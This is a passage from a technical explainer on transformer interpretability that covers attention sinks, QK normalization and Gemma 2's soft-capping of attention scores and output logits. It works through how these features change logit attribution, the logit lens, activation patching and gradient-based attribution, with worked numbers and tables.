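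The model can lower the required cosine between query and sink by pointing the other keys away from the sink. If they all have a cosine of -0.5 with the sink's key, and the rest of the query contributes nothing to their scores, a cosine of 0.66 between query and sink is enough. With 131,072 keys, the required cosine is 0.82. One special key can have this arrangement, though a typical key can't, and larger gains reduce the required cosines further. Sinks are therefore still possible in normalized heads, and the measurements show that they are weaker but not completely absent.

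Broad attention may have the same effect as a sink, which would make the sink unnecessary. Qu and colleagues note that value vectors partly cancel when a head averages many of them, so a head that spreads its attention evenly may also add little to the residual stream. If this happens in normalized models, some of the extra attention on irrelevant text in the Cohere experiment would be harmless. Comparing the size of head outputs in the two rotary models would help show whether it does.

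Sinks also depend on other parts of the design, such as position embedding. Yang and colleagues trained models without QK normalization that alternated layers with rotary embedding and layers with no position embedding. The layers without position embedding had strong sinks and attended to the needle. The rotary layers had no real sink, attended mostly to recent tokens and gave the needle almost no attention. A missing sink in a Qwen3 or Gemma 3 head therefore doesn't by itself show that QK normalization removed it.

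### What entropy comparisons can show

Entropy is the usual measure of attention sharpness, and a sudden fall in entropy is a useful warning sign during training. Entropy is less useful for comparing a normalized model with an unnormalized one, because it doesn't measure which tokens receive the attention.

Attention sinks are the main difficulty in using entropy to measure sharpness. Suppose one head puts 90% of its attention on a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 999 other positions, while a second head spreads its attention evenly over all 1,000. Their entropies are 1.0 and 6.9 nats. Neither head distinguishes between the 999 ordinary positions, but the first looks far more selective because of its sink. A model with weaker sinks will therefore have higher entropy even if its heads select relevant tokens just as well. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to add up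 to 1 corrects for this, and gives 6.9 nats for both heads.

Entropy can also make a selective head look diffuse. The head that gives 0.38 of its attention to one key among 131,072 has an entropy of 7.9, the same as a head that attends evenly to about 2,700 positions. Yet the weight on that one key is about 82,000 times the weight on any other. The largest weight describes this head better than entropy does. Entropies from contexts of different lengths also aren't directly comparable, because the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of positions.

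Comparing entropies on the same text can show that one model attends more broadly than another. An analyst can attribute the difference to QK normalization only if the models are otherwise the same, as the two rotary models at Cohere were. Qwen2 and Qwen3 differ in another way, because Qwen3's developers also removed the biases when they added QK normalization. Even in a matched pair, an analyst can't tell from entropy whether broad attention comes from small gains, poorly aligned queries and keys, or a lack of tokens that the head normally attends to. Separating these causes requires looking at the gains and the cosines directly.

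## Soft-capped attention scores

QK normalization limits attention scores by fixing the lengths of the query and key vectors. Gemma 2 instead computes scaled dot products without normalizing the queries and keys, then applies a soft cap to each score before the softmax.

### The cap and its slope

For a raw score s, the capped score is

y = c tanh(s/c).

*Gemma 2* sets c to 50 in the self-attention layers, so every capped score lies strictly between -50 and 50. For small inputs, tanh(u) is close to u - u³/3, which makes the capped score roughly s - s³/(3c²). With c = 50, the cap reduces a small score by about s³/7,500, or 0.13 for a raw score of 10.

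The slope follows from the derivative of tanh(u), which is 1 - tanh²(u). The chain rule adds a factor of 1/c, and this cancels the c in front:

dy/ds = 1 - tanh²(s/c) = 1 - (y/c)².

| Raw score | Capped score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 23.1 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |

Negative scores behave the same way with the sign reversed. The slope depends only on the ratio of the raw score to the cap, so in Grok-1, which has a cap of 30, the slope is already down to 0.42 at a raw score of 30.

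### What the weights still determine

Soft-capping leaves the attention head unchanged up to the tanh. With the RMSNorm denominators frozen, the raw score is therefore exactly bilinear and equals the sum of its feature-pair terms. An analyst can refactor W_Q and W_K as freely as in a model without a cap. The singular values of W_QK still measure strength, but only as contributions to the raw score.

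Because tanh is an increasing function, a key with a higher raw score than another still gets more attention after the cap is applied. An analyst who only wants to know which position a head attends to most can therefore ignore the cap.

Rounding can make keys with very large scores tie. In bfloat16, numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so if the software stores capped scores in that format, every raw score above about 167 becomes exactly 50.

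### Terms that no longer add up

The softmax receives the capped score, but the feature-pair terms add up to the raw score. With a cap of 50, if two feature pairs contribute 30 each, the raw score is 60 and the capped score is 41.7. Capping each term separately doesn't fix this, because each 30 becomes 26.9 and the two add up to 53.7.

Removing either pair leaves a raw score of 30 and lowers the capped score by 14.8. Removing both lowers it by 41.7, well over twice as much. An analyst could make the terms add up by multiplying each by 41.7/60, which gives 20.8 per pair, but this overstates the effect of removing only one.

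Removing a term F from a raw score s changes the capped score to exactly c tanh((s - F)/c). The analyst needs only the raw score and the term to compute this, whereas a head with QK normalization also requires the new length of the query or key. The tracing method that Franco and colleagues applied to Gemma 2 2B recomputes the attention weight after each removal, so it can include the cap with almost no extra computation.

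Comparing two keys allows a neater split. The logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights equals the difference between their capped scores, which is

y_1 - y_2 = m (s_1 - s_2),

where m is the average slope of the cap between the two raw scores. The raw difference is a sum of feature-pair terms, so an analyst can multiply each term by m and get an exact account of why one key received more attention than the other. But m depends on the raw scores themselves, including any part that both keys share and that cancels out of the difference.

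### When a shared constant matters

Because the cap comes before the softmax, attention weights are no longer invariant to shifts in the raw scores. Adding the same number to all of one query's raw scores now changes its attention weights. For example, the cap turns raw scores of 10 and 0 into 9.9 and 0. Adding 50 to both gives 60 and 50, which become 41.7 and 38.1, only 3.6 apart. The first key then gets about 37 times as much attention as the second, whereas without the cap it would get about 22,000 times as much, with or without the shift.

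The table shows how a raw gap of 10 shrinks as both scores rise.

| Raw scores | Capped scores | Ratio of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 9.9 and 0.0 | about 19,300 |
| 30 and 20 | 26.9 and 19.0 | about 2,600 |
| 60 and 50 | 41.7 and 38.1 | about 37 |
| 110 and 100 | 48.8 and 48.2 | 1.8 |

A negative shift flattens the attention in the same way, and a shift that brings large scores back towards zero sharpens it.

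A uniform shift in the raw scores can come from anything the keys have in common. If every key contains the same vector b, the query's dot product with b adds the same amount to each raw score. This is why an analyst can delete GPT-2's key biases without changing the attention pattern, whereas deleting them from a capped head would change it. In Gemma 2, rotary position embedding makes a shared vector's contribution vary with the distance between the tokens, but some coordinate pairs rotate so slowly that their part of the contribution stays nearly constant over many positions.

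Analysts who multiply out an attention score often drop the terms that are equal for all keys. In a capped head, those terms help set the cap's slope at each score. A feature on the query side that raises every score from around 0 to around 50 makes the head attend much less sharply, even though it favours no key over any other. The common terms should therefore stay in the calculation until the analyst has applied the cap.

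The cap also makes it harder to work backwards from an attention pattern to the raw scores. The weights determine the differences between capped scores but not their overall level. With a cap of c = 50, weights in a ratio of 37 to 1 could come from raw scores of 60 and 50 or from 3.6 and 0. An analyst who has the capped scores y can recover the raw scores with s = c atanh(y/c), but the result is very sensitive to rounding when y is near 50.

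### How much the cap flattens attention

A cap of 50 hardly limits sharpness in principle. Two capped scores can still differ by almost 100, which allows one attention weight to be about 10^43 times another. A more realistic case is a key that must receive 99% of the attention among 8,192 keys, the longest span in Gemma 2, while all the others score 0. Without a cap, it needs a score of 13.6. The cap raises the required raw score only slightly, to 14.0. A head of size 128 with per-head QK normalization and unit gains couldn't reach 99% in this case, since its scores can't exceed 11.3.

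The cap limits how strongly a head can favor one key when all the scores are large. Suppose one key has a raw score of 60 and the other 8,191 have 50. The first key would get 73% of the attention without the cap, but gets 0.4% with it. A head can avoid this by keeping most of its scores near zero, and many of Gemma 2's heads may well do so because they were trained with the cap.

Rybakov and colleagues describe the cap as an adaptive form of softmax temperature, a single factor that divides all scores to flatten the distribution. To illustrate this, they scale 16 random numbers so that the softmax puts all its weight on one of them. A cap of 10 spreads the weight over several numbers again, much as dividing the inputs by four would. A temperature shrinks every gap between scores by the same proportion, but the cap mostly weakens distinctions among the highest scores, which are often the ones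 an analyst cares about. With a cap of 50, for example, raw scores of 60, 50 and 0 become 41.7, 38.1 and 0. The gap between the top two scores shrinks to 36% of its original size, while the gap between 50 and 0 shrinks only to 76%.

How often this happens in Gemma 2 depends on how large its raw scores are. *Gemma 2* reports no measured raw scores in its description of the cap, and the cap of 50 alone doesn't show whether typical heads operate near 5 or near 100. For comparison, *QK-Normed MLA* tracked the largest score in a QK-Clip model, which fluctuated around 100, where the slope of Gemma 2's cap would be 0.07. Most scores in that model were presumably far smaller.

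An analyst can settle the question for a particular head by recording its scores just before the tanh. The range of these scores limits how much the cap can matter:

- If all of a query's raw scores lie between -5 and 5, removing the cap changes each attention weight by at most about 3%.
- Between -10 and 10, the largest possible change is about 30%.
- Between -20 and 20, a weight can change by a factor of up to 7.4.

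These are worst cases. The scores of keys that receive almost no attention matter much less, so the useful measurement is the slope at the few keys with the largest attention weights.

### Gemma 2 without its attention cap

When Gemma 2 came out, many people ran it without its attention cap because common versions of FlashAttention couldn't apply the cap. FlashAttention is a fast method that computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of scores. It computes the scores and the softmax within one kernel, a compiled routine that runs on the graphics processor, so a user can't insert the cap's tanh between them unless the kernel supports it.

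The first version of *Gemma 2*, dated 27 June 2024, reports that the team had therefore removed the attention cap from two libraries, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. The developers compared text generation with and without the cap and found that quality was "minimally impacted" across most evaluations, though they warned that some tasks might still suffer slightly. They gave no figures for this comparison and didn't report the 9B and 27B models separately. All the benchmark results in the report came from models with the cap, so users of those libraries were running a slightly different function from the one the developers had evaluated. The current version of the report omits this passage.

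The evidence for individual model sizes is informal and mixed. In *Flash attention 2 is not working*, a member of the Gemma team advised users of the instruction-tuned 9B model to disable the cap for fast inference and expect "minimal performance differences", which agrees with the report.

Results were worse with the 27B model. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, Hugging Face staff member lysandre attributed most of the issues with Gemma 2 to fast attention being on by default. The fix switched the 27B model to "eager" attention, the plain code that computes all the scores and applies the cap. When a user asked in *Default to 'eager' attention implementation* whether compressed copies of the model needed to be remade, lysandre replied that this was unlikely, since anyone running without the cap would have noticed the "bad results".

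Larger raw scores in the 27B model would explain the difference, but these remarks are weak evidence for that. They include no benchmark figures, and the fix replaced the whole attention implementation rather than the cap alone. The fast code also had other faults at the time. The 9B run reported by nalf3in2 crashed, rather than producing poor text, because the code lacked a setting for the sliding window that Gemma 2 uses in every other layer.

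Removing the cap always widens the gaps between scores, so the leading key gets more attention than it did in training. The change is worst where raw scores are high. If two keys have raw scores of 110 and 100, the ratio of their weights rises from 1.8 to about 22,000. Training does little to prevent such scores, because the cap's slope there is below 0.1 and only a small gradient reaches W_Q and W_K through them.

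Even a solid finding that removing the cap barely changes benchmark results wouldn't prove that raw scores are small. A head with raw scores of 60 and 0 gives practically all its attention to the first key with or without the cap. Other heads' attention patterns may change a lot without affecting a benchmark much. Circuit analysis often concerns a handful of heads on one prompt, so the developers' result is not a good enough reason to leave the cap out.

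The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, made the opposite choice and gave up speed. At the end of June 2024, *Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2* (abetlen, 2024) added both of Gemma 2's caps and disabled FlashAttention for the model. *CPU/CUDA* (JohannesGaessler, 2024), which a reviewer approved on 24 August 2024, later added FlashAttention support on CPUs and Nvidia graphics cards by applying the cap inside the kernel.

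The last advice in the thread that nalf3in2 opened is to upgrade Transformers and use FlashAttention 2.6.0 or newer. Context7's *flash attention*, a copy of the usage documentation, lists a softcap argument that turns on Gemma 2-style capping when set above 0. Speed is therefore no longer a reason to run the model without its cap, but the calling code still has to pass the value to the kernel.

For fine-tuning Gemma 2, the Transformers library printed a warning that strongly recommended eager attention. JaronTHU asked about this warning in *It is strongly recommended to train Gemma2 models with the `eager` attention*. Without the cap, high scores pass back their full gradient instead of a fraction of it, so fine-tuning would adapt the weights to a function that the original training never used.

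### Capping a score or normalizing its vectors

The cap acts on each score separately and barely changes small ones, whereas QK normalization rescales whole vectors regardless of score size. In the earlier example, with the query (1, 0) and the keys A = (3, 4) and B = (2, 0), the raw scores are 2.12 and 1.41. The cap lowers each by less than 0.002, so A keeps its attention weight of 0.67. Per-head normalization reverses the order and gives B a weight of 0.64, even though both raw scores were far too small to destabilize training.

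The length of the query vector also affects attention in a capped head. Doubling a short query almost exactly doubles its scores and makes the token attend more sharply, whereas per-head normalization cancels the change. A key feature orthogonal to the query can affect a normalized score but not a capped one.

For feature attribution, the cap is therefore easier to handle than QK normalization. Only feature pairs with a nonzero term affect a given score, and a single known function maps the sum of their terms to the softmax input. However, the analyst can no longer ignore terms that are the same for every key. With QK normalization, the analyst can still ignore such terms in the final score, because that score goes directly into the softmax.

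A model can use both QK normalization and soft-capping, as one of the designs trained by Rybakov and colleagues does. Its heads have size 64, so normalized scores with unit gains can't exceed 8, and a cap of 50 lowers a score of 8 by only 0.07. The cap could have added little to that model's stability unless learned gains or biases pushed its scores much higher. If they didn't, the model's small advantage over normalization alone was probably noise, which one training run per learning rate can't rule out.

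## Soft-capped output logits and direct logit attribution

Gemma 2 also soft-caps its output logits, with a limit of 30 compared with 50 for attention scores. Direct logit attribution can still account exactly for a token's raw logit, but the model computes its probabilities from the capped logits.

### Where the sum stops

*Agentic Large Language Models* bases direct logit attribution on the premise that the final logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs. In Gemma 2, with the final norm's denominator r frozen, this is true of the raw logit z_t but not of the capped logit y_t:

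z_t = u_t · x / r = Σ_c (u_t · c) / r

y_t = 30 tanh(z_t / 30)

The tanh acts on the total of the contributions, so no component has a capped contribution of its own.

The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2025) also applies the cap after the unembedding. An analyst who applies only the norm and the unembedding to a residual stream vector therefore gets raw logits, while the library's forward pass returns capped ones. To check a list of contributions against the returned logit, the analyst has to add them up and cap the total.

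As with attention scores, the cap preserves the order of the tokens. Greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest logit at each step, therefore produces the same text with or without the cap, unless rounding creates a tie. If the software stores capped logits in bfloat16, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two raw logits near 42 can tie after capping if they differ by less than about 0.6.

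Soft-capping changes the differences between logits, and therefore the probabilities and the loss. Suppose the right answer has a raw logit of 42 and its closest rival has 36. Gemma 2's cap turns these into 26.56 and 25.01, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 1.55. If these were the only two tokens, the answer's probability would be 82.5% with the cap and 99.8% without it, and the loss would be 0.19 instead of 0.002. Gemma 2 was trained with the cap in place, so a softmax over its raw logits will generally make it look far more confident than it is.

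### How deep Gemma 2's logits lie

Whether this matters depends on the size of the raw logits. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured them in the base version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using pairs of prompts that call for different answers. For example, a sentence that starts with "No farmer" calls for "any", and the same sentence with "The farmer" calls for "some". The raw logits of the two answers had a median size of 42, which is 1.4 times the cap.

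This measurement used the midpoint between the two prompts' final residual stream vectors, a vector the model never produces itself. The logits there were typically about 1.3 further from zero than the average of the two real runs, so the real logits should be only slightly smaller in magnitude. The median covers 57 tasks and only the answer tokens. The 2B and 27B models have the same cap but could have quite different raw logits.

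At a raw logit of 42, the slope of the cap is

1 - (26.56 / 30)² = 0.22.

A component that adds 1 to this logit therefore raises the capped logit by only about 0.22. This multiplies the token's odds relative to any other token by 1.24, compared with 2.7 in an uncapped model.

The measured depth is an absolute value, so a logit of -42 counts the same as one of 42. Another result in the paper suggests at least some of the logits were positive. In eight grammar tasks where the original prompt calls for "ever", the most effective change to the final residual stream lowered the logit of "ever" by about 41. A capped logit can't fall below -30, so the logit of "ever" must have started above roughly 11.

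The cap also makes it easier to lower a large positive logit than to raise it. A capped logit of 26.56 can rise by at most 3.4 but can fall by more than 50. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each pair of these prompts in both directions, lowering the original answer's logit accounted for 50% to 51% of the largest effect in the uncapped models and 72% in Gemma 2. The cap would explain this difference, but a comparison between different models can't isolate the cap's effect.

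### When a component helps the rival more

The usual projection onto u_a - u_b gives the right answer's logit and the rival's logit equal weight. Under a cap, a small change in the residual stream affects the difference through

σ_a u_a - σ_b u_b,

where σ_a and σ_b are the slopes of the cap at the two raw logits.

Suppose a component adds 2 to an answer with a raw logit of 42 and 1 to a rival with a raw logit of 15. Before the cap, the component raises the answer's logit by 1 more than the rival's. The cap's slopes at these logits are 0.22 and 0.79, so to first order the capped logits gain 0.43 and 0.79, and the component now raises the rival's logit by about 0.35 more than the answer's.

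A component that raises both logits favours the answer only if the answer's share is more than σ_b / σ_a times the rival's. This factor is 3.6 for raw logits of 42 and 15 but only 1.4 for 42 and 36, so the usual projection gets the sign wrong much less often for the closer pair. When the two raw logits are equal, the factor is 1 and the usual projection is correct to first order, apart from an overall scale.

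Attribution to a single token is more robust. All the contributions to one logit pass through the same cap, so the component with the largest raw contribution also has the largest effect on the capped logit. This holds whether the effect is measured with the cap's slope or by removing the component, as long as r stays frozen. An analyst can therefore still find which head did most to raise the answer's logit in Gemma 2, but needs the cap's slope at both logits to find which head did most to raise it above another token's logit.

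### A shift that all tokens share

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) illustrates how shift invariance affects attribution in an uncapped model. GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around -100, so splitting it among parts of the network mostly explains an arbitrary offset.

In Gemma 2, adding the same offset to every raw logit changes the output probabilities. In the earlier example, the raw logits were 42 and 36. If one component contributes 30 to every token's raw logit, then without it the raw logits are 12 and 6, the capped logits are 11.40 and 5.92, and the odds in favour of the answer are about 240 to 1. With it, the odds are 4.7 to 1, so the component makes the model much less certain. If the raw logits were negative, the same contribution would move them towards zero and make the model more certain.

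Projecting onto u_a - u_b assigns zero attribution to a component that adds the same amount to both logits. As with capped attention scores, the analyst has to keep this shared contribution in the calculation until after the cap.

Centring the unembedding has a similar problem. It subtracts μ · x / r from every raw logit, where μ is the mean unembedding vector. In Gemma 2, this moves the logits along the tanh curve by an amount that varies between token positions, so the centred model has different probabilities and a different loss.

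If a user turns centring on when loading a model that has an output cap, TransformerLens prints a warning that "softcapping is not invariant upon adding a constant" and turns centring off. However, the documentation for its separate weight-processing module lists centring as on by default and justifies this by the shift invariance of softmax, without mentioning the cap. Anyone who processes Gemma 2's weights with that module should turn centring off, or at least compare the model's log probabilities before and after processing.

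Centring is still safe after the cap. Subtracting the average capped logit from every capped logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the result goes straight into the softmax. To first order, a component c then contributes

(σ_a u_a - average over t of σ_t u_t) · c / r

to the centred logit of token a. This is more expensive than the usual calculation because the slopes are different at every position, so the analyst has to recompute the average over all 256,128 tokens each time.

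### Gemma 2 with and without its output cap

Tanyel and Ayvaz came across the cap while studying activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and measures how the output changes. They wanted to know why copying a single learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state. Their theory uses a first-order approximation to predict a patch's effect from the gradient of the logit difference at the midpoint between the two states.

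The approximation was tested on the last residual stream vector before the output in fourteen models. It was clearly less accurate in Gemma 2, the only model with an output cap. Gemma 2 was then tested again without the cap to find out whether the cap was responsible. The weights, prompts and residual stream vectors stayed the same, so only the final logits differed.

The table gives their five measures of how well the approximation works. The "first-order maximum" is the largest effect any single direction can have under the approximation. The last column shows how much of the gap between Gemma 2 and three uncapped models of similar size (from the Llama, Qwen and Pythia families) disappeared when the cap was removed.

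| Measure | With cap | Without cap | Uncapped models | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted effect of copying the whole state | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025–0.039 | 100% |
| Share of tasks where a learned direction beats the first-order maximum | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Error in predicting the first-order maximum from one angle | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046–0.050 | 74.5% |
| Agreement between the gradients of different prompt pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.98049 | 0.99988 | 0.99995–0.99996 | 99.6% |
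| Error in the predicted effect of copying only the gradient's direction | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.027–0.038 | 100% |

The angle in the third row is between the average change in the residual stream and the average gradient. The fourth row follows from the formula for the capped difference. In an uncapped model, all pairs of prompts with the same two answers have nearly the same gradient direction, u_a - u_b, and only the final norm alters it slightly. With a cap, the direction also depends on the two slopes, which vary from prompt to prompt.

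The effect of the cap is larger for the best possible direction than for the whole state. In the main set of 71 tasks, the largest effect of a single direction was typically 1.26 times the first-order maximum and was significantly above it in 47 tasks. Without the cap, it was not significantly above the first-order maximum in any task.

This is strong evidence that the cap caused most of the difference, because nothing else changed between the two measurements. Something else must account for the remaining gap in the third row. The comparison with other models is weaker evidence, because those models differ from Gemma 2 in many ways and because Tanyel and Ayvaz decided to analyse Gemma 2 separately only after seeing its results.

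They also offer an explanation for the errors, but mark it as exploratory. The curvature of tanh alone doesn't account for them. For a logit at the median depth that moves by a typical amount, about 10, the midpoint slope predicts the capped change to within 1.2%. The final norm makes the error much larger. Averaging two vectors of equal length that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, which RMSNorm then divides by a smaller number. The raw logits at the midpoint are therefore further from zero than the average of the raw logits from the two runs. The cap is flatter there, so the slope is too low and the approximation underestimates the real effect.

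Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this using the saved raw logits. They calculated that the cap adds about 0.136 to the logarithm of the ratio between the real effect and the predicted one. The figure would be only 0.030 if the final norm didn't bend the path between the two runs. The direct measurement was 0.127, close to the calculated 0.136, so the explanation works well for copying the whole state. For the largest effect of a single direction, the cap adds 0.26, and they have not explained the rest. The figure tends to be higher in tasks with deeper logits, as one would expect if the cap were responsible.

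### Four ways to attribute a capped logit

An analyst can still use several kinds of attribution on Gemma 2, but they no longer give the same results. The table shows four of them for the component that adds 2 to an answer logit of 42 and 1 to a rival logit of 15, with r frozen in all four.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contribution | How much did the component add before the cap? | 2.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
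| Slope-weighted contribution | What would a small change in the component's output do? | 0.43 | 0.79 | -0.35 |
| Slope averaged along a path from zero | What share of the capped logit belongs to the component? | 1.26 | 0.92 | +0.34 |
| Removal | How much would the capped logit lose without the component? | 0.46 | 0.80 | -0.34 |

Raw contributions add up to the raw logit. They are the right choice for studying what each component writes to the residual stream, but a poor guide to how much a component changes the probabilities.

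Slope-weighted contributions multiply each raw contribution by the slope of the soft cap at the actual logit. They don't add up to the capped logit. At a raw logit of 42, they total 9.1, while the capped logit is 26.6. They accurately estimate the effect of removing a small component, but when the logit is large, they understate the effect of large components that raise it and overstate the effect of large components that lower it. For example, a component that contributes 30 of the 42 has a slope-weighted contribution of 6.5, but removing it lowers the capped logit by 15.2. A component that contributes -30 has a slope-weighted contribution of -6.5, but removing it raises the capped logit by only 3.0.

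The slope is almost useless when logits are very large. At a raw logit of 60, it is 0.07, so every component appears to have almost no effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes the same problem with the final softmax, whose gradient vanishes when the model is highly confident, and stops at the logits partly for this reason. In a capped model, stopping at the logits avoids the problem only if they are the raw logits.

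If all the contributions grow together from zero to full size, the cap's average slope is y/z, or 0.63 for the answer. Multiplying each raw contribution by this average gives terms that add up exactly to the capped logit. By this method, the component in the table favours the answer, but by removal it favours the rival. The results differ because the average includes the early part of the path, where the answer's logit was small and the cap was steep, while removal uses only the last stretch, from 40 to 42, where the cap is fairly flat.

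To explain why a logit differs between two prompts, an analyst can average the slope between the two raw values instead of starting from zero. If the answer's raw logit rises from 30 to 42, its capped logit rises by 3.7, so the average slope is 0.31. A component whose raw contribution rises by 4 then accounts for 1.24 of the increase. This seems more useful than a path from zero, since a raw logit of zero has no special meaning in the model. It is also safer than using the slope from only one prompt. According to the theory that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, a gradient from one end of the path has about twice the error of a gradient from the midpoint.

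The most direct way to support a claim about a component's effect on the output is to subtract its raw contribution from each uncapped logit, apply the cap and recompute the softmax. As with capped attention scores, the effects of removing components separately don't sum to the total effect, so they can't be treated as shares of it.

Fully removing a component also requires recomputing r, and the cap can reverse how a change in r affects the gap between logits. Suppose a component is orthogonal to every unembedding vector, so direct logit attribution gives it a contribution of zero to every token, but it makes r 10% larger. Raw logits of 42 and 36 then shrink to 38.2 and 32.7. Without a cap, the gap would shrink from 6 to 5.5 and the model would become less certain. With the cap, the gap grows from 1.55 to 1.72 because both logits move to a steeper part of the curve.

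All four methods cover only a component's direct effect. An analyst who builds a graph tracing influence backwards from a logit must also choose whether to start from the raw or the capped value.

### The logit lens at middle layers

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) writes the logit lens as LayerNorm(z) W_U, where z is the residual stream after an earlier layer, and justifies it partly on the grounds that the map to the logits is approximately linear. In Gemma 2, that formula gives the logits before soft-capping. To get the probabilities the model would assign if it stopped at that layer, the analyst has to apply the cap as well.

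According to *PatchLens* (2026), researchers usually show the results as a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell holds the most probable token and one number, which may be the token's probability, its rank or the entropy of the prediction. The cap changes the probability and the entropy, but not the most probable token or any of the ranks.

The effect of the soft cap on the lens's probabilities varies with the layer. Suppose the two leading tokens have raw logits of 12 and 6 at a middle layer and 42 and 36 at the end. Counting only these two tokens, the uncapped lens gives the leading token a probability of 99.8% at both layers, while the capped lens gives it 99.6% at the middle layer and 82.5% at the end. An analyst could easily misread this drop as evidence that later layers reduced the leading token's advantage in raw logits, when they only added the same amount to both.

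The final norm removes differences in residual stream length between layers, so the size of a middle layer's raw logits depends on how closely its residual stream lines up with the unembedding vectors. These logits are not necessarily small, so the analyst has to measure their size at each layer.

For the logit lens, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* points users to accumulated_resid, which collects the residual stream after each layer. These vectors don't include the cap, since it comes after the unembedding. A simple test is to check that the lens at the last layer exactly matches the model's output. With Gemma 2, this test has to compare probabilities, because the top token will match even if the analyst has forgotten the cap.

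At the last layer, the capped probability is the correct one. At earlier layers, the capped and uncapped probabilities are both hypothetical, because the model never turns those layers' vectors into a prediction. The gap between two tokens' raw logits better measures how strongly a middle layer favours one over the other, since a shift shared by both doesn't affect it. The capped probability better shows how close that layer's prediction is to the final one.

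## Patching, gradients and attribution graphs in normalized and capped models

Methods for finding important components differ in how much of the model they run after a change. Activation patching runs everything that follows the change, including any caps and normalizations. Gradient methods replace the model with a linear approximation around one run. Attribution graphs hold some parts of the model fixed so that the rest becomes linear.

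### Patching and the choice of metric

The code example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* patches an activation with a function that replaces the model's own vector with one stored from another run. Everything downstream then acts on the patched vector as usual, so the measured effect needs no correction for soft-capping or QK normalization.

However, the effect is exact only for the chosen metric, and a cap makes different metrics give different results. The table shows how four patches change three common metrics in a hypothetical example where Gemma 2 gives raw logits of 42 to the right answer, 36 to a competing answer and 0 to a third token, ignoring all other tokens.

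| Patch | Raw logit difference | Capped logit difference | Log probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the answer by 6 | +6 | +1.09 | +0.12 |
| Lowers the rival by 6 | +6 | +2.16 | +0.17 |
| Lowers all three tokens by 30 | 0 | +3.93 | +0.19 |
| Raises the third token by 42 | 0 | 0 | -0.60 |

The first two patches change the raw logit difference equally, but the second changes the capped difference twice as much. The third makes the model's prediction much more certain without changing the raw difference. The capped difference is the log odds between the two tokens, so it's the right metric for how much more likely the model makes one than the other. Log probability is also affected by changes in other tokens' logits.

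Many studies divide a patch's effect by the total difference between the two runs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) scores patches in Gemma 2 9B this way and identifies 18 of the model's 672 attention heads as a circuit for off-by-one addition. This division doesn't cancel the cap's effect, because the cap's slope changes between the runs. If the answer's raw logit is 30 in one run and 42 in the other, a component responsible for 4 of those 12 points accounts for a third of the raw difference. Patching it into the lower run recovers 41% of the capped difference, while patching it out of the higher run removes only 26%.

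A simpler score counts how often a patch raises the intended answer's logit above the original answer's. The cap preserves the order of the logits, so this count is the same on raw and capped logits.

With QK normalization, a patch's effect also depends on whether it is made before or after normalization. In OLMo 2, replacing one head's key before normalization changes the shared denominator and therefore the scores of every other head in the layer. Replacing it after normalization affects only that head, or the heads that share the key.

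Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if two prompts have the same length, copying the residual stream at every position of one layer from the first prompt's run into the second's must give exactly the first prompt's output. The result also holds in Gemma 2, because both runs pass through the same cap, and it can be used to test patching code.

### A gradient's path back to the keys

Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the metric, taken in the corrupted run (the one that receives the patch):

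estimated effect = (clean activation - corrupted activation) · gradient.

The gradient passes back through several operations before it reaches a key in an attention head, and each operation multiplies it by a factor.

The output cap comes first and multiplies the gradient of each logit by the cap's slope.

The gradient then reaches the head's attention weights. Let g_j be the rate at which the metric rises per unit of attention on position j, and let ḡ be the average of these rates, weighted by attention. The derivative with respect to the softmax input for position j is

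A_j (g_j - ḡ).

This is close to zero when A_j is close to 0. It's also close to zero when A_j is close to 1, because ḡ is then almost equal to g_j.

The attention cap multiplies the gradient by the cap's slope. QK normalization contributes the last factor, the gradient of the normalized score with respect to the key k. This gradient has length ‖w‖ sin θ / ‖k‖, where w is the vector that combines the normalized query, the gains, the rotation and the scale, and θ is the angle between w and k.

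| Operation | When its factor is small | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | The logit is far from zero | 0.07 at a raw logit of 60 | Gemma 2 |
| Attention softmax | The weight is near 0 or 1 | At most 0.01 of the spread in g at a weight of 0.99 | All |
| Attention cap | The score is far from zero | 0.07 at a raw score of 100 | Gemma 2, Grok-1 (cap of 30) |
| QK normalization | The key points along w | sin θ = 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99 | Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 (shared across heads) |

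If the metric is a log probability, the final softmax adds another factor to the gradient, and this factor approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Stopping at the logits avoids this, but *Layer-wise Target Propagation* acknowledges that its method then misses components that suppress a token, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit in indirect object identification.

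### How an effect disappears

Suppose a Gemma 2 head compares two keys with raw scores of 60 and 30. Soft-capping reduces these to 41.7 and 26.9, so the first key gets practically all the attention. If a patch lowers the first key's raw score to 0, the attention moves to the second key. The answer's raw logit then falls from 42 to 32, but its capped logit falls by only 2.9.

The gradient in the unpatched run predicts almost no change:

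-60 × 0.305 × 0.00000036 × 10 × 0.216 = -0.000014.

From left to right, the factors are the change in score, the slope of the attention cap, the softmax factor, the raw logit at stake and the slope of the output cap. The two caps together shrink the estimate by a factor of 15, and the softmax shrinks it by a factor of almost three million. The attention cap helps here, because without it the scores would be 30 apart instead of 14.8 and the softmax factor would be about 10^-13.

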